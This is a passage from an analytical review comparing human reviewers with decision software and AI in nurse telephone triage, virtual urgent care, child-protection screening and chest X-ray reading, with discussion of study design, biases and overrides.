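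Nurses who disagreed with the software did not always override it. Some passed the decision to the GP, and some accepted a level they thought wrong, partly because managers checked recordings and expected them to follow the protocol. Others changed the inputs to get a different level. One nurse wanted an ambulance for a patient with pressing chest pain, but the answers so far did not produce a U1 urgency level. She set the pain score to "severe", which produced a U1 and meant she did not have to explain herself to the GP.

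The record of that call contains a U1 from the software and no override, so a researcher would credit the software with the nurse's decision. If nurses tinker wisely, the table overrates the software and understates the benefit of human judgment. If they tinker badly, some of their mistakes count as the software's. The records could also mislead a developer who trained a model on them, because they contain pain scores that no patient gave.

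The level recorded at the end of a call can also be wrong. In about a fifth of the stroke calls, the final level was unclear, sometimes because a nurse had told the caller she was sending an ambulance while the screen still showed U3. Three GPs who did not know the diagnosis had to decide what the final level had been. Nurses who override the software are prompted to give a reason, but they can leave it blank. A centre that counted overrides from its database alone would therefore miss some and know little about why nurses made the rest.

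The interviews describe how nurses reason, but they don't show which cues work. Team leaders had picked the nurses partly for their ability to reflect, and the nurses chose calls they had been unsure about, so the reasoning they describe may be more careful than in the average call.

### New information, clinical training or caution

A reviewer who upgrades more callers will catch more emergencies even if she has no information beyond what the software uses. Lowering the software's cut-off would also catch more. Before crediting nurses with extra information, researchers need to show that the nurses upgraded the right callers.

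The odds ratios in the table give a rough test of whether clinicians were only being more cautious, because greater caution alone would leave the ratios about the same. The ratio rose from 2.0 to 3.1 for chest discomfort and from 2.3 to 4.1 for strokes, although the lenient scoring of TIAs inflates the increase for strokes.

The counts for chest discomfort support the same conclusion. The software gave low urgency to about 815 callers, of whom 9 per cent had a serious event. The nurses' changes added a net total of about 178 callers to the urgent group, of whom about 35, or 20 per cent, had a serious event. If the nurses had chosen 178 low-urgency callers at random, they would have found about 17 who had a serious event.

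This is good evidence that the nurses chose better than chance, but weaker evidence that they knew something the software did not. They may mostly have upgraded callers at U3, just below the cutoff for urgent, who were probably at higher risk than callers at U5. A hospital could get that part of the gain by treating U3 as urgent. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to compare callers the nurses upgraded with callers at the same level whom they did not.

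Erkelens and colleagues believe that nurses and GPs pick up vital information which the software does not yet include. The results for breathlessness complicate this. Breathing is what a nurse can judge best by ear, yet nurses' changes to the software's urgency ratings did not help to find more of the seriously ill. The software may already have had most of the information that nurses could hear. Among callers whose recordings showed whether they could speak in full sentences, 24 per cent of those the software rated as high urgency could not, compared with 8 per cent of those it rated as low urgency. The study also did not include callers whose breathing was so dangerously impaired that nurses sent an ambulance at once, before reaching the questions about the complaint. Listening probably matters most for these callers.

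Spek and colleagues offer a different explanation. The most serious mistakes at Dutch centres usually involve missed heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, so nurses may find chest pain more stressful and raise the urgency more readily, which would reflect a lower tolerance of risk. They also suggest that nurses know how often neurological symptoms turn out to be serious. That knowledge concerns callers in general, and experts could write it into the rules.

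As in the Maltese emergency department, some overrides may reflect workload instead of the patient's condition. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* mentions instinct and a busy schedule at the centre as reasons why nurses change the software's level. A downward change made because no doctor is free could look the same as one made because the patient sounded well.

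The effect of clinical training is hard to isolate because nurses often shared the decision with a GP. They consulted the GP in about 59 per cent of the stroke calls, and a GP took part in 48 per cent of the breathlessness calls, so some of what looks like a nurse's insight may be a doctor's. Of the 24 nurses in the interview study, 20 had qualified as doctors' assistants and only two as nurses, so their training was also more limited than their title suggests. Experience seemed to matter, as beginners were more inclined to follow the software or ask the GP, while experienced staff were more inclined to overrule the software or tinker with it.

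A Danish comparison suggests that more medical training does not necessarily make telephone triage safer. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls and found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3 per cent of the calls GPs handled and 3.7 per cent of those nurses handled with decision software. The nurses over-triaged significantly more often than the GPs. Greater caution would explain both differences, but the study can't show whether that caution came from the nurses or from their software.

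Nurses who use the same software also differ from one another. In *The effect of attitude to risk on decisions made by nurses*, O'Cathain, Munro and colleagues (2007) asked nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's telephone service, about their attitudes to risk and examined the decisions those nurses had made. To tell which nurses had better information, researchers would also need the patients' diagnoses.

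Most call handlers at NHS 111, England's telephone triage service, are not clinicians, and they follow rule-based software. A nurse, paramedic or doctor may then check some of the cases that the software has directed to an ambulance or emergency department. A clinician who reviews only these cases can reduce over-triage but can't identify patients whose urgency the software rated too low. Each downgrade either avoids an unnecessary journey or misses a patient who needed urgent care, so a high downgrade rate doesn't show that the checks work. To find out whether they do, the service would have to track what happened to the downgraded patients, including any who went to hospital anyway.

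Such a check often involves a second conversation, so it is hard to tell where its benefit comes from. The clinician has more training than the handler and perhaps a different tolerance of risk, but may also hear different answers. *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres*, a systematic review that includes an analysis of 40 NHS 111 calls, lists the decision software and the handler's way of communicating among the factors involved. If a caller misunderstood a scripted question, asking it again more clearly could correct the urgency rating.

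### What better rules could take over

The Dutch nurses may have done better than the software partly because its rules were weak. A high rating from the software raised the probability that a caller with chest discomfort had a serious event only from 14 to 17 per cent.

Adding facts that nurses already hear on every call could improve the triage rules. *Additional predictors of stroke and transient ischaemic attack in BEFAST positive patients* concerns callers with the standard warning signs of a stroke, such as trouble with balance, vision, face, arm or speech. Only 76 per cent of those who had a stroke or TIA received a high urgency rating. The paper suggests taking age and sex into account, for example by raising the urgency for elderly people and middle-aged men. A nurse who upgrades an 80-year-old because of age is using information the software lacks, but would not be if the rules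 included age.

For chest pain, *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that two short point scores outperformed the Dutch protocol, as they would have led to fewer unnecessary referrals while missing a similar number of major events. Nurses' overrides, by comparison, reduced misses but raised more false alarms. Testing the scores on live calls has proved difficult. In *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, by Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026), only 280 of 1,254 eligible patients consented and completed the study, and people who are willing and able to do that may be less ill than the rest.

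A centre that adopted better rules could not assume that all its nurses' overrides would still help. If the new rules already accounted for age, for example, a nurse who kept upgrading elderly callers out of habit would be counting their age twice. Overrides based on how a caller sounds or what a relative says would still be useful.

### A learned model before a video visit

The clearest comparison between clinicians and a learned model in remote care comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in the United States. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) examined 461 visits there from June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms.

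Patients first spent around five minutes answering about 25 questions in an automated chat. Software from the company K Health combined the answers with their medical records, ranked the possible diagnoses, and suggested prescriptions, tests and referrals. It used several models trained on a telehealth clinic's records and hand-written rules based on guidelines. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decisions about both treatment and urgency.

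The physicians therefore had everything the patient said and showed during the visit, while the AI made its recommendations before it began. The physicians had to scroll down to see those recommendations, and nobody knows how often they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, called this its "major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care in Virtual Urgent Care*.

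The physician and the AI agreed fully in 57 per cent of visits, which meant choosing the same group of diagnoses, the same drug and dose, the same types of test and the same kinds of referral. A disagreement could therefore be minor. Experienced physicians then rated both sets of decisions in all 199 visits with a disagreement and in 85 of the others, chosen at random. Two physicians assessed each case separately, and a third joined if their scores were far apart. Zeltzer and colleagues weighted the results to represent all 461 visits.

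| | AI's initial recommendations | Physicians' final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The scores were equal in the remaining 67.9 per cent of visits. The AI's advantage was greatest for urinary symptoms, where the raters preferred its recommendations in 41 per cent of cases and the physicians' in 9 per cent.

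If the physicians had read the AI's recommendations, their final decisions would be joint ones, rated worse than the AI's alone. If they hadn't, the study only compares physicians with an AI and doesn't test joint decisions. In either case, the extra information from the visit did not raise the physicians' overall ratings above the AI's.

Having information the AI lacked did seem to help physicians in some cases. Zeltzer and colleagues concluded that physicians adapted better to information that changed during the consultation, while the AI was better at identifying critical warning signs and following guidelines. A patient might tell the doctor something she had left out of the chat, which the AI's recommendation would not reflect. The raters could consider such details, and their instructions gave the example of travel plans, which might affect whether an antibiotic was reasonable for a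 borderline sinus infection.

The raters preferred the physician's decision in about one visit in nine, so a clinic that always chose the better decision would have outperformed the AI alone. This advantage would shrink if the AI could revise its recommendations after hearing the consultation. The AI would capture less of what the physician learned by looking at the patient, unless it could also interpret the video.

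The ratings probably favoured the AI in two ways. An "optimal" decision had to follow guidelines, and K Health had built guidelines into its software. A doctor who departed from them for a good reason depended on the raters to recognise that reason. The raters also worked from a transcript of the video visit. If a physician decided against a referral because the patient looked well and moved easily, but didn't say so, the transcript would not contain her reason.

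The raters knew which decisions came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted and analysed data and helped rate the cases. Cedars-Sinai, whose researchers helped design the study and interpret its results, runs the clinic in a joint venture with K Health. The lead author, Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University, supervised the statistical analysis, and the company had no say in the conclusions. These safeguards do more to limit bias in the conclusions than in the ratings. The raters agreed well with one another, but raters who share an expectation about the AI can agree and still be biased. It would have been safer to use independent physicians who did not know which decisions came from the AI.

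The ratings also measure the quality of decisions, not their effects on patients. Zeltzer and colleagues did not compare patient outcomes under each set of recommendations, and could not have done so fully, because patients received only the physician's. The Dutch researchers could judge both ratings against the same diagnosis, but a diagnosis can't show whether a different prescription would have worked better.

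The choice of visits matters at least as much. The researchers included only types of symptom for which the AI had already proved accurate, which excluded 290 of the clinic's 1,023 visits. They also left out of the comparison 133 visits in which the software estimated that the probability of a patient needing an emergency department was neither high nor low. In those visits it withheld its recommendations and suggested only that the physician consider a referral. These were the visits in which a patient's appearance or a remark from a relative could most easily have changed how urgent the case seemed.

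## Child-protection screeners and a risk score

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a child-protection agency must decide whether to send an investigator. American agencies get about four million such calls a year and can't visit every family. The screeners who decide know what the caller has alleged. Some agencies also give them a risk score, which a model calculates from administrative records, such as the family's past dealings with the agency. Screeners are therefore in much the same position as a nurse with triage software, and their equivalent of under-triage is failing to investigate when a child is in danger.

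Child protection has also produced two kinds of evidence that are hard to get in medicine. In one county, a fault made a tool that was in use display wrong scores for about a year and a half. In another, researchers ran a randomized trial and tracked what happened to the children.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. One of its two models predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. Each model gives every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees the highest score of any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, although a screener can still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

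The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zero. The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if it had little or none. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions on 11,802 reports. They left out reports that the law required the agency to investigate.

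The fault created a natural experiment because reports with the same displayed score had different correct scores. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. The two rates would have been the same if screeners had simply followed the displayed score. Screeners investigated 66 per cent of all reports marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that the tool had marked by mistake.

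Screeners were better at making up for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. They investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones, except among the highest displayed scores. Like the Dutch nurses who upgraded callers with chest pain, they mostly erred on the side of caution.

De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether the tool influenced screeners at all, because a screener who never looked at the score would also have seemed to correct it. The agency investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool was introduced. But among cases whose correct removal score was 18 or more, the rate rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Screeners were evidently using the score, though they did not always follow it.

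### What the screeners may have known

The fault replaced numbers with zero, which made no difference to families whose true number was zero. The scores that came out too low therefore presumably belonged mostly to families with longer records, and these families might have worried a screener whatever the score was.

A follow-up with the same short title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), supports this suspicion. It compared reports with the same correct score, allowing for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Its regression implies that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct, as long as the error did not remove a mandatory label. If screeners had only been correcting the wrong scores, the odds would have been equal. A low score is unlikely to make a screener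 more worried, so these reports probably contained something alarming that even the correct score did not reflect.

The recalculated scores have another weakness. Some differed from the displayed scores because information about the case had changed since the call, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged abuser. New information from an investigation could have raised the recalculated score and made the original look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes had little effect on the scores.

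The follow-up also tempers the finding about reports marked as mandatory by mistake. Screeners investigated a smaller share of these than of mandatory reports in general, but perhaps still more than they would have without the label. The regression suggests that a mistaken label roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, although the estimate is imprecise. Among the families investigated, those with a mistaken label were less likely to receive services or have an earlier case reopened. Fogliato and colleagues interpret this as a slight automation bias, in which screeners accepted the tool's output without checking it enough. Screeners who thought the label was wrong could also have investigated because they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

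These results don't show whether the screeners' better information came from the allegation, which they had heard or read, from the administrative records, where they could see the history that the faulty query had missed, or both. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the records a key reason for the result. If the model received a zero instead of the correct record, screeners who could see that record had information the model lacked, but only until someone repaired the query. The study is therefore good evidence for letting reviewers see the original data, and weaker evidence that hearing the allegation gives them a lasting advantage. These screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and later recruits might not have the same skill.

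Investigators' later decisions suggest that the screeners were often right. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Because of selective labels, there is no equivalent figure for families that nobody visited.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

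In one of Colorado's largest counties, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomized whether these teams could see a risk score. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group, so teams saw no scores for control-group families during the trial, except for a few whose household had changed.

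The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. Its developers had trained the model on about 500,000 past records, mainly of earlier contact between agencies and members of the household. The model did not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports was not sent to the state servers where the model ran. A team heard the whole allegation read aloud, looked up the score if it was available, and then discussed the case until everyone agreed. According to meeting notes, teams consulted the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

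Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm, starting 30 days after a family entered the trial. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 43 per cent to an increase of 2 per cent (p = 0.068), so chance could explain the difference.

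The evidence is somewhat stronger when injuries are combined with five other kinds of visit, including those related to drugs or avoidable illness. An index of all six was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046), and all six components fell. The researchers had chosen the components in advance, but not this way of combining them. A simpler count of the same visits fell by 13 per cent (p = 0.100). For some families in the score group, a technical problem kept the team from seeing the score, and their children did no better than the control group. This makes it more likely that the score caused the improvement.

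### Using a score without following it

Teams with the score did not investigate more high-scoring families, so that cannot explain the result. With or without the score, teams investigated about 30 per cent of children, and the rate hardly rose between the lowest scores and the highest. This seems strange, because children with higher scores later suffered more harm.

A high score does not always justify an investigation. It may come from a long history that the agency already knows about. The agency had investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little. Conversely, Colorado law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is 1.

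Teams with the score chose different children to investigate from among those with similar scores. The best evidence on these choices comes from the children they decided not to investigate. Randomization made the two groups of families alike at the start, and no investigator visited these children after the first decision, so less harm in the group with scores would probably mean that the teams were better at recognizing who could safely be left alone. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in that group, although this result is only marginally significant. Investigators sent by teams with the score were also more likely to find an injury, doing so for about 11 per cent of children, compared with 6 per cent for teams without it.

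The social workers already had access to nearly everything the model used, but finding it and adding it up took effort. Grimon and Mills suggest that once the score summarized a family's history, the teams could think harder about what it left out, including the new allegation and what had changed.

The discussion notes offer some support for this. When screeners had the score, the notes were 4.3 percentage points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039), and 4.1 points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). The discussions did not get longer. Almost all the reduction in harm was among more complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

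This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the lists of words and the notes varied in quality. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that looking up any number reminded teams to consider the family's past. A trial that gave some teams a short written history and others a score would help separate the two explanations.

If the explanation is right, a summary of familiar information can improve a decision by changing what people do with the rest of their time. The mathematical model of overlapping cues leaves out this effect. In that model, a person who already has most of the AI's cues gains little from its advice. But the Colorado teams had access to nearly all of the score's inputs and still seem to have benefited, perhaps because they had never had time to use them all.

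Grimon and Mills also suggest that leaving some information out of a score may help people work well with it, because staff then know what they can add. Their trial did not test this, because every team that saw a score saw one from the same model. It is therefore unknown whether a model that also used the allegation would have helped more or less.

### An estimate for full automation

The trial compared teams with the score to teams without it. To show complementarity, the teams with the score also had to do better than the score alone, but the law did not allow a group in which the score made every decision. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. To do this, they divided the control group, whose teams had decided without a score, into four groups.

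| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the real outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
| Team did not investigate | Reduce the child's harm by an assumed benefit | Use the real outcome |

The assumption in the top right favours automation, because a visit may have made some of those children safer. The benefit in the bottom left is unknown, so the researchers tried a range of values. At every value below one standard deviation, the range they consider realistic, the actual decisions of teams with the score led to less harm than automation would have, but the difference was not statistically significant.

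The trial's abstract states that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation, which is a stronger claim than this estimate can support. Still, a near tie is more encouraging for the teams than it looks. The larger the assumed benefit, the harder both assumptions are to believe, because investigations would have to help the children selected by the score and do nothing for those selected only by the team. The comparison also applies only to this score, and a model that also used the allegation might do better alone.

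As a compromise, a hospital or agency might require staff to act on the highest scores and let them use their judgment on the rest. When Colorado teams could not see the score, the children with a score of 20 whom they left uninvestigated later experienced harm nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with about 0.1 when teams could see it. Teams that saw the score seem to have found most of the children at high risk of harm without being required to investigate, so compulsory investigations would have added less.

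### Racial disparities

A score built from administrative records can reproduce inequalities in those records. The first version of the Allegheny tool used data on public assistance, criminal history and publicly funded mental-health care, so it had more data on families who relied on public services. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the screeners' decisions with a rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. Under the rule, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher under the screeners' decisions.

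After the county supplied corrected data, the researchers repeated the analysis. The table shows the new results from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table's last row is calculated from their counts of children whom the tool marked as mandatory.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
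|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Rule: score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Rule: mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The rule based on a score of 15 would select more children for investigation than the screeners did, which could explain some of its larger gap. But the mandatory label covers far fewer children than the screeners investigated, and its gap is also larger than theirs. The screeners' own gap was almost the same before and after the tool arrived, so they avoided adopting the score's disparity rather than removing one from their own decisions.

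Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors. Most apparently did not set out to equalize the rates, since screeners also investigated many Black children whom the rule would have left alone. They considered the details of each report and gave less weight to history that seemed irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a screener who checked the parents' records only for signs of drug abuse. The screener said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

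In the Colorado trial, giving teams the score seems to have corrected a racial disparity in their decisions. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the score investigated Black children far more often than others, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. This result rests on only 170 Black children in the whole trial. Automating the decisions would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated.

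A smaller gap between groups does not always mean better decisions, because one group of children may be in greater danger. To tell whether the decisions were better, researchers need to know which ones were right, and the Allegheny data can't settle that. Cheng and colleagues first found that the score alone was more accurate than screeners using it, at 51.0 per cent against 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the screeners were more accurate, at 50.4 per cent against 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

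### Removal from home as a measure of risk

That comparison counted an investigation as correct if the agency removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. It counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But the decision can affect both outcomes. An agency is less likely to remove a child whom no investigator has visited, and a visit that prevents a removal can look like a mistake, just as a nurse's upgrade can when it leads to successful treatment.

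Removal is also too narrow a measure. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that many children at risk need help that doesn't involve separating the family. An agency that concentrated on likely removals could neglect these children. They report that screeners consistently treated some kinds of case as high risk although a model trained on removals did not. If removal were the only test, overriding the model in these cases would count as an error. But consistency doesn't prove the screeners right, since they may share a mistaken belief.

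The hospital records in the Colorado trial avoid much of this problem because the agency doesn't decide which children get injured. But they miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit, including cases where nobody takes an injured child to hospital. The trial found no clear change in removals, but it was too small to detect even a fairly large one.

### What carries over to medical triage

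Triage software that draws on electronic records can have the same kind of fault as the Allegheny tool. If a missing diagnosis reaches the model as "no previous illness", the model may underestimate the patient's risk. A nurse can catch the error by asking the patient or opening the file, but only if she has time. Colorado's teams shared the work among several people, and a quarter of their discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, much longer than a triage nurse usually has.

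The division of work in Colorado may be worth copying in medical triage. Many triage tools rely on vital signs and the main complaint, which the nurse already has. A tool that summarized years of medical history would give her information she couldn't read in a few minutes and leave her free to look at the patient. Hong and colleagues found that history alone predicts hospital admission well, which suggests that such a summary would be informative, but no one has tested whether it would make nurses more observant.

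Screeners' private information is probably easier to automate than a nurse's, because screeners usually work from a caller's words and a language model could read a written account of the call. The Colorado score lacked the allegation because of where the county stored its text. A nurse can see that a patient looks grey, but this is missing from the record, so a model could not get it from stored text.

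Disregarding a high score is also more dangerous in an emergency department. A family with a high score may gain nothing from another investigation if the agency visited last month, but a patient at high risk of collapse nearly always needs to be seen soon. A hospital would have good reason to worry if its nurses saw patients with high and low scores equally quickly, even though the same pattern in Colorado was associated with less harm to children.

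## Radiologists with and without the patient's history

In the cases so far, researchers could not control what the reviewer knew and had to infer it from decisions and outcomes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) controlled it by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They separately varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's prediction. The first version of the paper came out in 2023 and the latest in August 2026.

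### Four ways to read an X-ray

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. A radiologist saw each one by itself, with the AI's prediction, with the patient's history, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can help when the X-ray is ambiguous. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer if not.

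The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings: a cloudy area in the lung, and an abnormality of the heart or the space between the lungs, like the one the junior doctor missed on Richard's film.

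Most of the radiologists read each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed.

Many of these findings have no definitive test, and follow-up test results suffer from selective labels. The researchers therefore asked a panel of five experienced chest radiologists to read every case with the history. They counted a finding as present if the average of the panel's probability estimates was above 50 per cent, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel.

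### The effect of each kind of information

When the radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the panel's verdicts by 22.6 percentage points on average. Adding the patient's history reduced this error by 0.9 points, or 4 per cent. Adding the AI's prediction raised the error by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Giving radiologists both had no detectable effect beyond the two separate effects combined.

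The AI did not help the radiologists, although its AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78 per cent of them. Optimally combining its predictions with theirs would have given an AUC of 0.88. The radiologists did take the AI's prediction into account when they saw it, moving their own probabilities about 18 per cent closer to it.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was below 20 per cent, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Part of this pattern would probably appear without any AI, because someone who gives an unusually confident answer on one reading will tend to give a less extreme one on the next.

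These results depend on whose judgment counts as correct. The researchers repeated the analysis with other standards, and the table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the changes in average error in percentage points, all with a standard error of about 0.4.

| Standard | Radiologists with a lower AUC than the AI | Adding the AI's prediction | Adding the history |
|---|---|---|---|
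| Expert panel | 78% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Expert panel, clear-cut cases only | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| Expert panel, present if above 30% | 78% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

Agarwal and colleagues call their results qualitatively robust. That is fair for the finding that the AI didn't help, but less so for the finding that the patient's history did, because the benefit disappears when the panel setting the standard had not read the history. A panel that hasn't read the history can't credit a radiologist for using it well, but one that has may credit her for drawing the same mistaken conclusion from it. The experiment can't separate these explanations without an independent test of what was wrong with the patients, so the evidence that the history made radiologists more accurate is weaker than the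 headline result suggests.

The claim that the AI beats most radiologists also depends on the standard used. When the other participants set the standard, the AI did better than slightly under half of the radiologists. This comparison probably favours the radiologists, since they may share habits that make them agree with one another.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find out why the AI's prediction did not help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their opinions:

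log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(own odds)

A radiologist who weighs everything correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and adjusts the likelihood ratio for what she has already seen. The researchers compared this model with one in which she treats the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading. The second model fitted the data much better, with a weight of 0.26 on the AI's prediction (*b*) and 0.88 on her own opinion (*d*). The radiologists gave the AI's prediction far too little weight compared with their own opinion, which the paper calls automation neglect, and ignored the overlap between the two.

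In the earlier example, a nurse who counted some evidence twice raised a risk estimate from 10 per cent to 47 per cent, when the correct figure was 18 per cent. With the estimated weights, a radiologist in the same position would arrive at about 20 per cent, because her two mistakes would almost cancel out.

Giving the AI too little weight doesn't offset the error of treating its prediction as separate evidence when the overlap between what the AI and the radiologist see reverses the prediction's meaning. Suppose 15 per cent of patients have a finding, the radiologist sees an obvious patch and estimates 60 per cent, and the AI gives 30 per cent. Because 30 per cent is high compared with the average patient, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence raises her estimate to about 64 per cent. But if the AI normally gives much higher figures for patches like this one, she should have lowered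 her estimate. Giving the AI too little weight makes the increase smaller, but her estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap would move radiologists' assessments in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction raised the average error by 4.2 points. In the 25.1 per cent where the theory predicts a clear benefit, it lowered the error by 9.5 points. The grouping relies partly on the unassisted readings, so these changes may include some natural variation between one reading and the next.

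Of the two errors, the neglect of overlap has better support. After Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for over- and underconfidence, the version that ignores overlap still fitted best, but *b* and *d* became 0.60 and 0.64. With nearly equal weights, there is little sign that radiologists favoured their own opinion over the AI's. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect in a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, so the evidence for it does not come only from these radiologists.

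Another possible explanation is that the AI's percentages were too high. In the largest group of readings they averaged about 31 per cent, whereas the panel found a cloudy area in about 16 per cent of cases and an abnormality of the heart or central chest in about 13 per cent. A model can rank patients well even if all its percentages are too high. But radiologists who took a prediction of 30 or 40 per cent at face value would have raised their own estimates when they should have lowered them, and radiologists did make that error in that range. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. The distinction matters because correcting inflated percentages is much easier than retraining hospital staff.

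### Which radiologists gained

About 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for what distinguished them from the rest, using the same 227 people but all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions. Average accuracy was 90.1 per cent without the AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so a radiologist who always answered "absent" would have scored higher.

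Among radiologists who were equally good at judging their own accuracy, the less accurate ones gained more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their real accuracy gained more. A difference of one standard deviation in either accuracy or the ability to judge it corresponded to a difference in gain of about half a percentage point or slightly more. The association with confidence was not statistically significant in every subgroup, and neither result shows that training people to judge their own accuracy would help. Such training could plausibly help, because a radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong can tell when to take advice.

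### Giving each case to one reader

Agarwal and colleagues then asked how a hospital that runs the AI first should use its prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They added the harm from wrong decisions to the cost of a radiologist's time, which they set at $10 a patient, and chose the option with the lowest total at each level of the AI's prediction.

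For cloudy areas in the lung, the AI's prediction helped radiologists most when it was close to zero, but in those cases the AI did better alone. In the middle of the range, radiologists did better than the AI, and better still if they had not seen its prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction was therefore rarely the best choice. The AI should decide nearly every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. If the cost is much higher, radiologists should take part in 51 per cent of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. Compared with radiologists reading everything, the most accurate policy made less costly errors and saved $4.90 of the $10.

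The policy is a calculation from the experiment's readings, and it rests on several assumptions:

- Radiologists read as they did in the experiment, even when they know that they receive only the cases the AI could not settle.
- The hospital is interested in one finding at a time. If a radiologist has to open the film anyway to look for a fracture, leaving the cloudy patch to the AI saves little.
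- The panel's opinion is a good enough substitute for the truth.
- Radiologists go on misweighing the AI's prediction. If they weighed it correctly, the best policy would have them read with the AI in most cases where a miss is expensive.

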